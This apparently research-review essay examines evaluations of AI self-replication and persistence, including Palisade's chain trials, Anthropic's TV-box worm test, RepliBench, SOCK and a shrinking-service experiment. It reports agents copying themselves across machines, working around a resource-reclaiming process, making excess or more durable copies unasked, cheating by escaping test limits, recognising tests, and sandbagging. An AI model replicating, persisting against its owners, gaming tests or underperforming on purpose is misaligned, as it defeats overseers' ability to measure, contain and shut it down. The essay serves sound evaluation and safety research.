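Air and colleagues think the most likely bottleneck for replication in the wild is finding machines that an agent can reach and break into, and that are powerful enough to run the model. Only a small share of servers on the internet have suitable processors. The trials did not test this step, because the instruction told the agents where the target was. On the other hand, the team did not tune the software around the open models or train any model for the task, and either might have raised the rates.

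Outside specialists were sceptical for related reasons. One of the cybersecurity experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that copying a full language model "is not like copying a small worm across a network", and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate at present because of the resources it needs. The experts also expected that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would look suspicious. Air and colleagues partly accept this, but reply that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models. This is a reasonable reply, because those places also have machines that could run a copy. On an ordinary office network, the transfer would stand out and few machines could run the copy.

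### Cheap home devices

A replicator that could run on household electronics would have far more machines to choose from. Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic investigated this in October 2026. Their study has several parts, and what each headline number means depends on which part it comes from.

The researchers first tested whether everyday devices could run a useful model. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which connect a television to the internet, for about $55 each. No single box, with 4 gigabytes of memory, could hold the model they chose, a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, so each ran a small piece of it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, a token being a short piece of text that is often part of a word. At that speed, a plan of 1,000 tokens takes about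 43 minutes, so the hardware can run the model, but very slowly. The researchers connected the boxes themselves, so the result doesn't show that an agent could do so.

Another part tested whether small models can set up a running model on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters did so on 8 of the 9 types of hardware that Zhou and Freeman tried. This matters because an ordinary worm can only use the kinds of machine its author prepared it for.

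Small models also improved when they could leave notes for later copies. Nolan reports that the first generation succeeded at the set-up task 45% of the time, and that the best result among later generations was 84%. In Palisade's chains, success fell from one link to the next, possibly because of installation problems that written notes could plausibly remedy. However, the two experiments used different models and tasks.

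The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes the end-to-end test, which used a sealed-off network of eight cloud machines running software that imitates Android devices, instead of real TV boxes. The researchers placed an AI worm on one machine, with the task of finding the others, copying itself to them and setting up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed the whole cycle, reaching all eight machines in 4 of 5 trials. With only five trials, the 95% interval around that 80% success rate runs from roughly 38% to 96%.

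None of the smaller models completed the cycle. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, though they call this a rough estimate.

Two features of this test limit what it can show. The imitation devices accepted connections without a login, so the worm didn't have to break in. GLM-5.2 was also too large to run on the devices, so it directed the copying from a separate server and was not itself copied. Switching off that server would presumably have ended the spread.

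### The objections to Anthropic's study

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, was the most outspoken critic. Nolan quotes him as saying that the researchers had "engineered" the experiment to succeed and that it still did not show what their headline claimed. His reasons were that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that the programs had orders to spread, and that the target machines required no login. The Dispute Index lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of *The Register*, a technology news site.

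The complaint about orders is the weakest, because Zhou and Freeman were testing whether models can spread. The orders would be a serious flaw if the two had claimed that models tend to do so.

Kurtzer and the researchers agree that the test required no login. Zhou and Freeman say that leaving entry open makes their result an upper bound on real-world success. The 4 out of 5 figure is not a rate of successful attacks, because the test involved no attack. But open entry is less artificial for this kind of hardware than it would be for a bank's servers, because people have already broken into such devices at scale. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, notes that Kimwolf, a conventional network of hijacked devices, infected more than two million of them, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes. The test doesn't show whether a small model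 could break in by itself.

The separate server is a more serious problem, and it makes the claim that the study did not demonstrate self-replication largely right. Self-replication in the usual sense requires a model that can both carry out the sequence and fit on the devices, and no model in the test did both. GLM-5.2 could carry out the sequence but was too large for the devices. The small models failed at the sequence, and although they came closer to fitting, one running copy of the 26-billion-parameter Gemma still took up all 15 TV boxes.

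A model that fits on a single cheap device can still be unreliable. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) describes giving a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model control of three household devices from a small home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model followed its rules at first, then switched on a garage light that was not on its list. This was one evening's informal trial of an older model, but it suggests that a model of that size is far from planning its own spread.

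Zhou and Freeman acknowledge the gap. They describe their evaluations as simplified, and Saxton quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The disagreement is over whether incomplete pieces justify a public warning that small models may be months away from replicating. That warning depends on a forecast that assumes a trend will continue. If it does, a small model will be able to complete an exercise with open entry, which would remove the objection about the server but not the one about the login. That would still be a significant change, and it seems sensible to say so before it happens, provided that readers can tell the forecast from the result, which some of the headlines made difficult.

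None of the study's main results measures how long a copy would last on a device. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator to be difficult to stop because no single switch would turn off every copy. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes their advice to prepare for a world where replicators "are here to stay". Both are inferences from how widely the copies would be scattered. However, Stanciuc reports that such a replicator would probably need a day or more to make each copy and would have to send large files between devices that normally never communicate. An internet provider could notice this traffic and cut off the infected devices.

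## Tests of keeping access over time

Persistence must be tested separately because none of the copying trials shows whether a copy would still be there a week later. Few public tests exist, and they measure quite different things under the name "persistence".

### What persistence covers

A working copy can stop for many reasons. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population of agents that grows only if new ones appear faster than old ones disappear. An agent may disappear because it has used up its compute budget or lost access to its machine, or because somebody has found it and shut it down. Coping with these events takes different abilities, so it helps to separate three things that evaluators call persistence:

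- *Running without faults.* The copy keeps working while nothing around it changes. It doesn't crash, run out of disk space or lose track of what it was doing.
- *Surviving routine changes.* Machines restart, passwords expire and companies reclaim servers they no longer need. Nobody is looking for the copy, but any of these events can end it.
- *Surviving removal.* Somebody has noticed the copy and is trying to get rid of it, and will try again if it comes back.

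A copy that merely runs without faults may be no harder to remove than any other program. The public tests measure a copy's ability to survive attempts to remove it least, even though this ability matters most for loss of control.

Official definitions differ in emphasis. The AI Security Institute's definition includes not coming back under human control, so it covers surviving removal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, describes persistence as continuing to operate despite attempts to shut the system down, but its examples include replication as well as attacks that deter people from regaining control. Its laboratory evidence is a study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied code and weights that researchers had presented as its own to new servers. In RepliBench's scheme, that is evidence about copying. The study doesn't show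 that the copy could survive attempts to shut it down or remove it, so the survey's statement that persistence "has only been demonstrated in certain laboratory settings" slightly overstates what models have been shown to do.

"Persistence" has still more meanings in research on ordinary agents. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of what agents can do, argues that "persistence is not one capability" and distinguishes six kinds, including resuming a paused task, remembering earlier encounters, and keeping permission to act after the original job is over. The review recommends reporting each one separately. This advice also makes sense for replication, because an agent that can resume yesterday's coding job hasn't shown that it could keep control of a server its owner wants back.

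### RepliBench's persistence tasks

The AI Security Institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Its announcement of RepliBench gives only one example of a persistence task, called Command & Control, in which a model must follow a fixed specification to build a system for directing a network of machines. The institute places this kind of task among the more complex in the benchmark.

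A fixed specification makes the task practical to score, because testers can compare the finished system with it instead of waiting months. However, the task then measures whether an agent can build a system, not whether it can keep access. An agent could meet the specification and still lose every machine the following week.

Failure at the task is more informative, but it doesn't prove that a model can't persist, because a single copy on a neglected server might last a long time without any system for directing other machines.

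In spring 2025 the AI Security Institute found that models struggled to "set up robust and persistent agent deployments from scratch". An agent starting from scratch has to design the whole deployment, and can make an early mistake that shows up only much later. The institute's results for the third quarter of 2025 show the same pattern.

Reluctance may explain some of this weakness. The institute saw models skip important subtasks that looked ethically dubious, submit incomplete solutions, and end their runs early despite instructions not to. It reports this for the benchmark as a whole, but reluctance probably lowered the persistence scores more than the scores for obtaining compute, because a system for directing a network of machines looks more suspicious than a rented server. Still, an agent that gives up on long tasks would be bad at persistence whatever its reasons.

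### SOCK's two scales

*SOCK* scores replication and persistence separately, each from 0 to 5. In general terms, the levels are:

| Level | Replication | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies a file within its own folder | Nothing outlasts the program that started it |
| 1 | Starts a new program on the same machine | Something keeps running after that program ends |
| 2 | Copies itself to a neighbouring environment | Something starts again later by itself |
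| 3 to 5 | Reaches remote machines, then whole networks | Takes increasingly deep control of the machine |

Separate scales for replication and persistence are a good idea, because a program can spread widely but disappear at the first restart, or stay on one machine for years without spreading. However, the five tasks cover only the bottom of each scale. Their levels, with replication first and persistence second, are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0).

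Only two of the five tasks require any persistence. *SOCK* reports that models reached level 2 on both scales, but no task goes higher, so this result doesn't show whether they could reach levels 3 to 5. A more important gap for replication is that no task requires a copy to reach a new environment and persist there. Both persistence tasks take place on the agent's original machine, and the one task that involves copying to another environment doesn't require the copy to last.

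In the task at persistence level 2, a harmless script can stand in for the agent. By default, the test environments have about 2 gigabytes of memory and 1 gigabyte of disk space, far too little for the weights that Palisade's agents had to move. *SOCK* therefore tests whether an agent can keep a small program running, a necessary skill but a common one among server administrators.

Eight models attempted each task once, and 26 of the 40 attempts succeeded (65%). Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.5 passed all five tasks. Grok 4 passed three, and GPT-5 and three Claude models passed two each. The results table doesn't show which tasks each model passed, but according to the accompanying analysis, the tasks with persistence or copying between environments "set the ceiling in this suite". The four models with two passes would fit this if they passed the two tasks that required neither.

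*SOCK* also gives each model an overall score, which is a poor guide to persistence. For each task the score has roughly the form

score = 100 × success × depth × speed × stealth × skill × economy

where depth counts generations of copies, skill combines reasoning, tool use and recovery from errors, and economy falls as the agent uses more of the machine's resources. None of the factors increases with how long a copy lasts. Speed does count, and an agent that takes exactly the expected time to make its first copy loses half its marks for being slow. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which passed everything, came last with 7.58 because it was slow and went heavily over budget on two tasks.

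Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two tasks and tied for first place with 52.76, which doesn't seem possible. A failed task can earn at most half marks for success, and with one generation of copies the depth factor is at most 0.78. The overall score is the geometric mean of the five task scores (the fifth root of their product), so a model that fails three tasks can get no more than

100 × 0.78 × 0.5^(3/5) ≈ 51

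and either the score or the number of passes is probably a mistake. The pass counts are easier to interpret, although a single attempt at each task can't separate a reliable model from a lucky one.

*SOCK* describes the user as someone who wants to prevent replication, but nobody plays that role in the tests. A monitoring program logs the agent's actions but doesn't interfere. The persistence tasks therefore measure whether something keeps running and can restart when nobody tries to remove it.

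### A service that keeps shrinking

In a Shanghai AI Laboratory experiment described in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, an agent runs as a service on a managed group of machines, with several copies of the service sharing the work. An automated process works against the agent by repeatedly reducing the number of copies to free up resources. The agent's instructions are to keep the service continuously available and to take appropriate measures if copies start to disappear, but they don't mention replication.

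The process soon undoes the obvious response, which is to add copies to the existing service. The agent has to realise this and set up a separate service that the process isn't shrinking. The laboratory scores each run on the same four milestones as *Dive into the Agent Matrix*: noticing the problem, forming an intention to act, making a working copy, and solving the problem, which here requires the separate service.

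The researchers ran each of 21 model variants ten times. Some variants were the same model with its step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. Eighteen of the 21 reached the first two milestones in every run, so the agents rarely failed to notice the problem. Totals calculated from the published percentages show that the agents made a working copy in 131 of 210 runs (62%) but reached the final milestone in only 25 (12%). Fourteen variants never reached it.

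For some models, the ability to copy was a poor predictor of the other results. "Too many copies" means more copies than the task required.

| Model | Made a working copy | Reached the final milestone | Made too many copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 20% | 60% |
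| o4-mini | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80% | 0% | 0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the final milestone most often, and o4-mini and Mistral Small never reached it. A test that measured only copying would have ranked those two highest and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the middle. With extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet copied itself more often (90% of runs) but reached the final milestone less often (40%). With only ten runs per setting, the difference could easily be chance.

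In logs from individual runs, Qwen2.5-72B kept raising the number of copies in the old service each time the number fell, and tried nothing else. Another agent set up a separate service and then tried to create the same one again, apparently without noticing that it had already finished. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a subtler mistake in one run. After setting up a stable new service, it saw that the old one was still shrinking and concluded that it needed to create another new one.

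Every variant that ever reached the final milestone also made too many copies in at least half of its runs. The automated process only shrinks one service, so it doesn't react to the extra copies, but a person looking at the system probably would. Success against this process is therefore weaker evidence that a variant can survive removal than the laboratory's word "escape" suggests.

### What the shrinking service measures

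*Dive into the Agent Matrix* compares this experiment with a calmer one, in which the agent had to cope with a rise in requests from users. All 13 variants in the main comparison completed the calmer task more often. Completion rates were 100% on the calmer task and 0% in this experiment for Qwen2.5-72B, 90% and 0% for o4-mini, and 100% and 40% for Claude Sonnet 4. These differences alone don't show that the threat itself made the agents perform badly.

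However, the two tasks also required different responses. When more users arrive, the agent should add copies to its existing service. When a process is shrinking that service, adding copies to it doesn't work. An agent that always added copies to its existing service would score well on the calm task and zero on the other. The experiment shows clearly that an agent can copy itself and still respond incorrectly. It is less clear that pressure caused the gap in scores, since the harder task also required a change of plan.

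How often the agents made too many copies also changed between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 never did so in the calm task but did in 90% of runs when its service was shrinking, while Qwen2.5-72B went from 100% to 0%. An agent's restraint in the calm task is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave when its service is shrinking.

A low score on the final milestone could also reflect unwillingness rather than inability, and the milestones alone can't separate the two. The process exists to save resources, and some models may have thought they had no authority to work around it by setting up a separate service. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, noticed the problem and intended to act in all ten runs but never made a copy. Qwen2.5-72B looks much more like a case of inability, since its log shows that it tried repeatedly to solve the problem without understanding why it was failing.

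The experiment mainly tests whether an agent can persist through routine changes. Companies regularly reclaim computing resources, and the automated process here doesn't look for the agent or follow it to its new service. A run succeeds once the new service is working, so the final milestone doesn't measure how long the service stays up. Agents using closed models, such as GPT-4o, copied only their software and still depended on the model developers' servers.

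The models date from 2024 to mid-2025, although the laboratory's report came out in February 2026. Current models are much better at long tasks and would probably reach the final milestone more often, so the scores are an outdated measure of what AI systems can do. But the distinction between making a copy and understanding what threatens it still applies.

### How the public tests compare

*CyberPersistBench* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It starts after a break-in, when the agent already has restricted access to a machine, and scores installing something there separately from keeping it there. The agent has to cope with security controls that the researchers set up in advance and with planned disruptions to the system. However, the defenders don't adapt to what the agent does, which the paper lists as a limitation.

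| Test | Running without faults | Surviving routine changes | Surviving removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (Command & Control example) | Indirectly, by building a system | Not measured directly | Not measured directly |
| *SOCK* | A small program outlasts the one that started it | Starting again later | No |
| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* | No long-term measure | An automated process shrinks the service | No defender who searches |
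| *CyberPersistBench* | Not its focus | Planned disruptions | Fixed defences only |
| Air and colleagues | No | No | No |

Air and colleagues list "persistence under defender response" among the things AI could add to a computer worm. This is a forecast that their trials didn't test.

### Why lasting is hard for a model

Keeping a copy running may not take much intelligence if nothing goes wrong. A simple program on a server that nobody touches can run for years, and an agent that sets up its copy well may have little to do afterwards. This gets harder when something changes, because the agent then has to notice the problem, find its cause and fix it.

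An agent also gets feedback on maintaining access much later than on renting a machine. A badly prepared copy may run perfectly until its machine restarts three weeks later, and by then the agent that made the mistake may no longer be running to correct it. If the agent is still running, it would need to remember what it did or find a good record of it.

An agent that runs for a month has to summarise or discard most of its history to stay within its model's context limit, and a mistake in the summary affects later decisions. If it wrongly notes that a machine has failed, it may abandon a working copy of itself or waste money replacing it. *SOCK* describes a related problem, in which an agent's context becomes "contaminated" and its decisions get worse, especially after several generations of copies. Small errors can therefore accumulate even when the model is good at each task.

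The shrinking-service runs suggest that an agent also needs to know when to stop making changes and copies. Each unnecessary change risks breaking something, and extra copies use up resources. Benchmarks rarely require this skill, because most tasks reward the agent for doing something and end once it has done it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February that agents "reliably fail on longer tasks", lose track of their progress and often can't adapt to unexpected obstacles. This is still generally true, but agents have improved quickly. The report said the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every seven months on average, while Air and colleagues cite a newer estimate of roughly four months. METR reported in November 2026 that public models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

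The 27-hour figure measures how long a skilled person would need to do the work, not how long an agent can stay running on a machine. An agent may finish much sooner. The tasks also have answers that testers can check, whereas persistence has no natural end. In September 2026, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* still found the public evidence "substantially stronger for completing bounded episodes" than for managing obligations over weeks or months. Current models could therefore be better at persistence than anyone has shown.

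### Why lasting is hard to test

The simplest test would be to start a copy and check whether it is still running a month later. Cost isn't the main obstacle, at least for a small model. Ten 30-day attempts would cost about $7,200 to $14,400, based on Palisade's figure of one to two dollars an hour for a suitable processor. Testing larger models would cost more, but a government institute or an AI company could still afford it.

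The length of a persistence test is a bigger problem. In Palisade's trials, Anthropic's models improved so much within nine months that the result of a nine-month persistence test on the oldest model would have been of little use for judging new ones by the time the test finished. A developer deciding whether to release a model can't wait that long either.

Testers can save time by causing disruptions on purpose, as *CyberPersistBench* and the Shanghai experiment do. An agent can then face several restarts or shortages in one afternoon. This is a reasonable test of whether the agent copes with particular events, but it misses mistakes that build up slowly between them, as well as any disruptions the testers didn't think to include.

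Including a defender who reacts is harder, because skilled human defenders are expensive and two teams may defend the same network quite differently, which makes scores difficult to compare. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) uses AI agents as the defenders. It compares attacking agents on the same practice networks with and without these defenders, who use three strategies of increasing sophistication. In an earlier phase without defenders, the attacking agent had compromised every machine, so those networks could no longer show how much defence would matter.

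The comparison measures success at attacking, not how long an attacker keeps its access. Using AI defenders also makes the result depend on two models, so the attacker's score can fall when the defender improves, even if the attacker's ability hasn't changed. A score against one set of defenders is therefore hard to translate into a claim about how long a copy would last against a company's security staff, let alone against several companies and a government working together.

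Testing on real systems would provide realistic opponents, but it raises the same safety and comparability problems that led the AI Security Institute to simulate cloud providers and banks. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) suggests that security tests in general use both a stable set of tasks, for comparison, and a second set that testers keep up to date.

That helps with outdated tasks, but it doesn't make a persistence test on the open internet acceptable, because the better the agent did, the harder it would be for the testers to end the test. Even closed experiments need some care here. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports that in an experiment not designed to test long-term persistence, agents twice made their copies more durable without being asked, and the researchers had to undo the changes.

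## What the scores count and what they leave out

In the best-known result on AI self-replication, the AI Security Institute found that success rates on RepliBench rose from under 5% for the best model of early 2023 to over 60% for two models by summer 2025. This is strong evidence of fast progress on the component tasks, but the 60% is an average across those tasks, not the probability that a model can replicate. In principle, the average could have risen this far without models getting any better at keeping access to compute.

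### What goes into the average

The figure covers 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations, drawn from all four capabilities. The institute normally gives each model ten attempts at a task, takes the share that succeed, and averages those shares across tasks. A task that a model completes in three of ten attempts enters the average as 30%.

A model that is fairly good at everything can get the same average as one that is excellent at some tasks and hopeless at others. If the 11 evaluations count equally, a model that always passes seven and always fails four scores

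7 / 11 ≈ 64%

and the four failures could include every test of persistence. The institute hasn't published how the 11 divide among the four capabilities, or separate scores for each capability in 2023, so it isn't possible to work out how much each one contributed to the rise.

It has published a breakdown for the third quarter of 2025, which gives the top score among the five best models on each capability:

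| Capability | Top score |
|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | 80% |
| Obtaining compute | 84% |
| Copying onto new machines | 46% |
| Keeping access | 70% |

The four scores average 70%. If the score for copying had been zero and the others the same, the average would still have been 58.5%, which is close to the famous figure. Multiplying the scores gives a very different number:

0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70 ≈ 0.22

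The 22% figure only illustrates how far an average can be from the chance of completing all four stages. It would be that chance if each score were the chance of getting through one stage and the stages were independent. Neither is really true, since each score is an average over tasks of varying difficulty and different models may hold the top scores.

The 70% score for keeping access doesn't fit the institute's own summary very well. The institute describes models as struggling at both of the later stages, but 70% is only ten points below the top score for obtaining weights. Both could be true if the other four models did much worse, since the 70% belongs to one model and the summary describes the group. Still, copying is clearly the weakest stage by top score. The persistence score should also be interpreted carefully, because the one persistence task the institute has described doesn't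 check how long a copy lasts.

### How much to read into the trend

The average is uncertain because it covers only 11 evaluations. The institute measures this uncertainty with the standard error, the spread of a model's success rates across evaluations divided by the square root of the number of evaluations. For the imaginary model that always passes seven and always fails four, the standard error is about 15 percentage points. Real models have less extreme results, so theirs is probably smaller. A rise of more than 55 points is far too large to be due to chance, but a ten-point difference between two models would mean little.

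The true rise may have been slightly steeper than the published one. For some models released before 2025, the AI Security Institute tested a later version but plotted the result at the original release date. If the later versions were better, the early scores are a little too high.

Both models that scored above 60% were closed. According to external data the institute cites, open models are four to eight months behind closed ones in general ability. On that basis, an open-weight model would have reached 60% by about early 2026. The institute suspects that open models fall further behind on long tasks with many steps, such as replication, so reaching 60% may have taken longer.

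The AI Security Institute said in December 2025 that it aimed to publish regular editions of its trends report, but by late October 2026 it had published no newer RepliBench scores. It reports that the length of cyber tasks models can complete has been doubling faster than before. Current models would very likely score well above the 2025 figures, though it's unclear which of the four capabilities would have improved most. The 2026 results from Palisade and Anthropic can't substitute for new RepliBench scores because they come from different tests.

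### One success in ten attempts

The institute's spring 2025 announcement used another measure, pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a task succeeds. The best model, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, but on only 9 when tested on the hardest version of each. So in at least six families the model could do some of the work, but ten attempts at the hardest version would all fail at least half the time.

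If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, all ten fail with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰, so

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

A pass@10 of 50% corresponds to *p* ≈ 6.7%, so a model can reach it on a task that it fails fourteen times out of fifteen. The AI Security Institute introduced the result by writing that the latest models "can reliably succeed at many of the core subtasks". That may well be true, but a pass@10 above 50% doesn't establish it.

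The measure is also hard to convert back into an ordinary success rate. Suppose a family has two tasks and its score is the average of their pass@10 values. The family scores 50% if the model succeeds at each task 6.7% of the time, but it also scores 50% if the model always succeeds at one task and never at the other, which is an ordinary success rate of 50%. A family score of 50% is therefore compatible with any ordinary success rate from 6.7% to 50%.

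Whether it is fair to allow ten attempts depends on the consequences of a failure. Pass@10 is a reasonable measure for filling in a sign-up form, because an agent that does it badly can usually try again. But an agent that tries to move weights past a developer's security may alert someone on the first failure and get no second attempt, so the success rate on a single attempt is much more informative for that task.

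### Surviving every day

Persistence reverses the arithmetic. An agent trying to obtain a machine needs to succeed only once, but a copy trying to last a month has to get through every day of it. If the copy survives each day with probability *s*, independently of the other days, it survives *n* days with probability *s*ⁿ. With daily survival of 95%,

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

so only about one copy in five would still be running after 30 days. To have an even chance of lasting that long, a copy would need daily survival of about 97.7%. These numbers are an illustration, because none of the public tests measures daily survival.

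The table compares the two kinds of task over ten attempts or ten days.

| Chance each time | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 50% | Almost 0% |
| 20% | 89% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 90% |

A model whose success rate per attempt rises from 50% to 90% gains almost nothing on pass@10, which requires only one success in ten attempts, but gains a great deal on a measure that requires every attempt to succeed. A high pass@10 is therefore very weak evidence that an agent could keep a copy running, even if both tasks required the same skill.

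A single daily survival rate assumes that every copy faces the same risk. Real machines surely differ in risk, so this assumption makes long-term survival look worse than it would be. Suppose half the copies are on neglected machines where nothing ever goes wrong, and the other half survive each day with probability 90%. Average survival on the first day is 95%, but because all the losses come from the second half, about 52% of the copies remain after 30 days. If every copy had a 95% chance of surviving each day, only about 21% would remain.

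The chance of persisting also depends on the number of copies. If ten copies each have an independent 21% chance of lasting the month, the chance that at least one lasts is about 91%. That figure is probably too high, because copies of one agent share the same weaknesses and a single countermeasure might remove them all.

### Refusals

Air and colleagues left runs in which the model refused the task out of Palisade's success rates, and this made a large difference for some models. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate at the first link, for example, is 19% without refusals and 7% with them.

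| Model | Runs | Refusals | Successes | Rate without refusals | Rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, first link | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, third link | 421 | 327 | 6 | 6% | 1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72.5% |

Excluding refusals is the right choice for measuring capability, because a refusal gives little information about what the model could have done. But some of the comparisons in the Palisade paper depend on that choice. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 tie at 33% when refusals are excluded, but Qwen3.6-27B, the smaller model, is well ahead when all runs are counted. Air and colleagues also point out that Qwen3.5-122B scores higher than Claude Opus 4, at 19% against 6%. Over all runs, the scores are 7% and 6%, which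 is no real difference.

The runs that remain may not be typical either. The researchers used 22 versions of the instruction, some of which gave the agent more information about what to copy. The Qwen models refused inconsistently. If a model refused some versions more often than others, its success rate comes mostly from the versions it accepted, which could raise or lower the rate.

The rate over all runs can change a lot even when the model hasn't changed. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of runs at the first link of Palisade's chains, none at the second and 78% at the third. Refusals give some real protection when a model is closed, and it makes sense to count them when estimating how often an ordinary user's request would succeed. They give much less protection when a model is open-weight because, as the AI Security Institute notes, people can cheaply remove its trained refusals. For an open-weight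 model, the rate without refusals is closer to what a determined person could achieve.

The UK AI Security Institute warned that refusals and skipped subtasks could distort RepliBench's results, but it hasn't published how common they were. Where a refusal counts as a failure, the score understates what the model can do.

### Models that recognise a test

The RepliBench models that noticed the simulation and refused to finish scored lower than they otherwise might have. Noticing the simulation could also raise a model's score, if the model is more willing to deceive a person or attack a machine once it has worked out that neither is real. That would help a capability test, since the testers want to see the model's full effort. It would be a serious flaw in a propensity test, because the model's behaviour would no longer show what it does when the people and machines are real.

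The problem has probably grown since 2025. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI believes its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, and may then give the answers evaluators expect. Inconsistent data or unrealistic replies from simulated tools can reveal the test. RepliBench relies on simulated companies and people, so a newer model might well recognise it as a test more often than the 2025 models did.

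### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This is the most worrying distortion for safety, because a developer could release a model wrongly believing that it lacks a dangerous skill.

There is good evidence that models can sandbag when told to, doing worse on tests of dangerous skills while performing normally on harmless ones. The evidence that they do it unprompted is much weaker. The institute used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no case in which a model's written reasoning mentioned an intention to underperform. In a few cases, models identified the situation as a test and acted differently.

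A standard rule of thumb helps to show what a null result of this size is worth. When an event occurs in none of *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*, which for 2,700 transcripts is

3 / 2,700 ≈ 0.11%

That would be very reassuring if the monitor caught every case. If it caught only one in ten, the limit would be about 1.1%. The search therefore makes open, widespread planning to underperform unlikely in those runs, but it provides almost no limit on sandbagging that models never write about.

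The institute's work on detection gives some reason for concern about that second kind. It tested monitors that read a model's output and reasoning, and "deception probes" that look for signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity. On small models, the probes worked well at every difficulty level, while the monitors got worse as tasks became harder. On a larger model doing a task with many steps and tools, both became less accurate. One likely reason is that honest mistakes are common on hard tasks and can look deliberate. Replication tests consist largely of hard tasks with many steps, so it is difficult to detect a model holding back on them.

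### False reports and cheating

A false report of success can raise a score only if the grader relies on the agent's final message. If the grader checks the machine or the account instead, the run counts as a failure, and the score may be too low because the model might have succeeded had it tried.

The other is cheating, which is harder to exclude because the model does reach the goal. The AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, warns that a model may appear to have a skill when it has exploited a weakness in the task. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the cheating rates for five models on a set of cyber tests, with 475 runs per model. They range from 7.8% (about 37 runs) for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (about 67 runs) for GPT-5.4. The shortcuts included searching the web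 for answers and getting around the limits of the test environment.

RepliBench has no published cheating rate, and the models in the July study are newer than those behind the 60% figure. As a rough upper limit, if 14% of all runs had succeeded by cheating and the graders had missed every one, a true score of 46% would appear as 60%. The actual effect was probably much smaller, since not every attempt to cheat works and testers catch some of those that do.

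The study also weakens the null result on sandbagging. CyberScoop quotes the institute's finding that models that cheated "often did not reason about it in their chain-of-thought", the written record of their reasoning. If models can cheat without writing about it, they could presumably underperform on purpose the same way. Asking them afterwards is not much help, because they called their cheating wrong less than half the time.

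An agent that cheats on a replication test by escaping the test's limits hasn't shown the skill the testers wanted to measure, but it has got past restrictions, which is at least as relevant to whether people could contain it. Testers should therefore exclude such runs from the score but keep a record of them.

### Simplified tasks and limited effort

The tasks are easier than their real equivalents. The institute's simulated providers don't investigate suspicious customers, and an agent that fails one component can still attempt the next. The scores therefore overestimate an agent's chance of success outside the laboratory. The overestimate is probably largest for persistence, because a real owner or provider who found an unwanted copy would try to remove it.

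A second bias runs in the opposite direction. The institute says it may underestimate models' maximum capabilities because it often can't train them further, doesn't give them as much computing power per task as possible, and doesn't always build special software around them. The same RepliBench score can therefore understate a model's best performance on the tasks and still overstate its chance of real success. Nobody has measured either error for replication, so it would be wrong to assume that they cancel out.

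The institute's cyber tests give some idea of how large the second error might be. After two weeks of work on the scaffold around one leading model, the model's success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points. The best scaffold needed about 13% as much text from the model as the unimproved one to reach a 25% success rate. A well-resourced group could spend far longer on such improvements, and an agent paying for its own compute would benefit from the lower cost as well as the higher success rate.

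## Why persistence matters for loss of control

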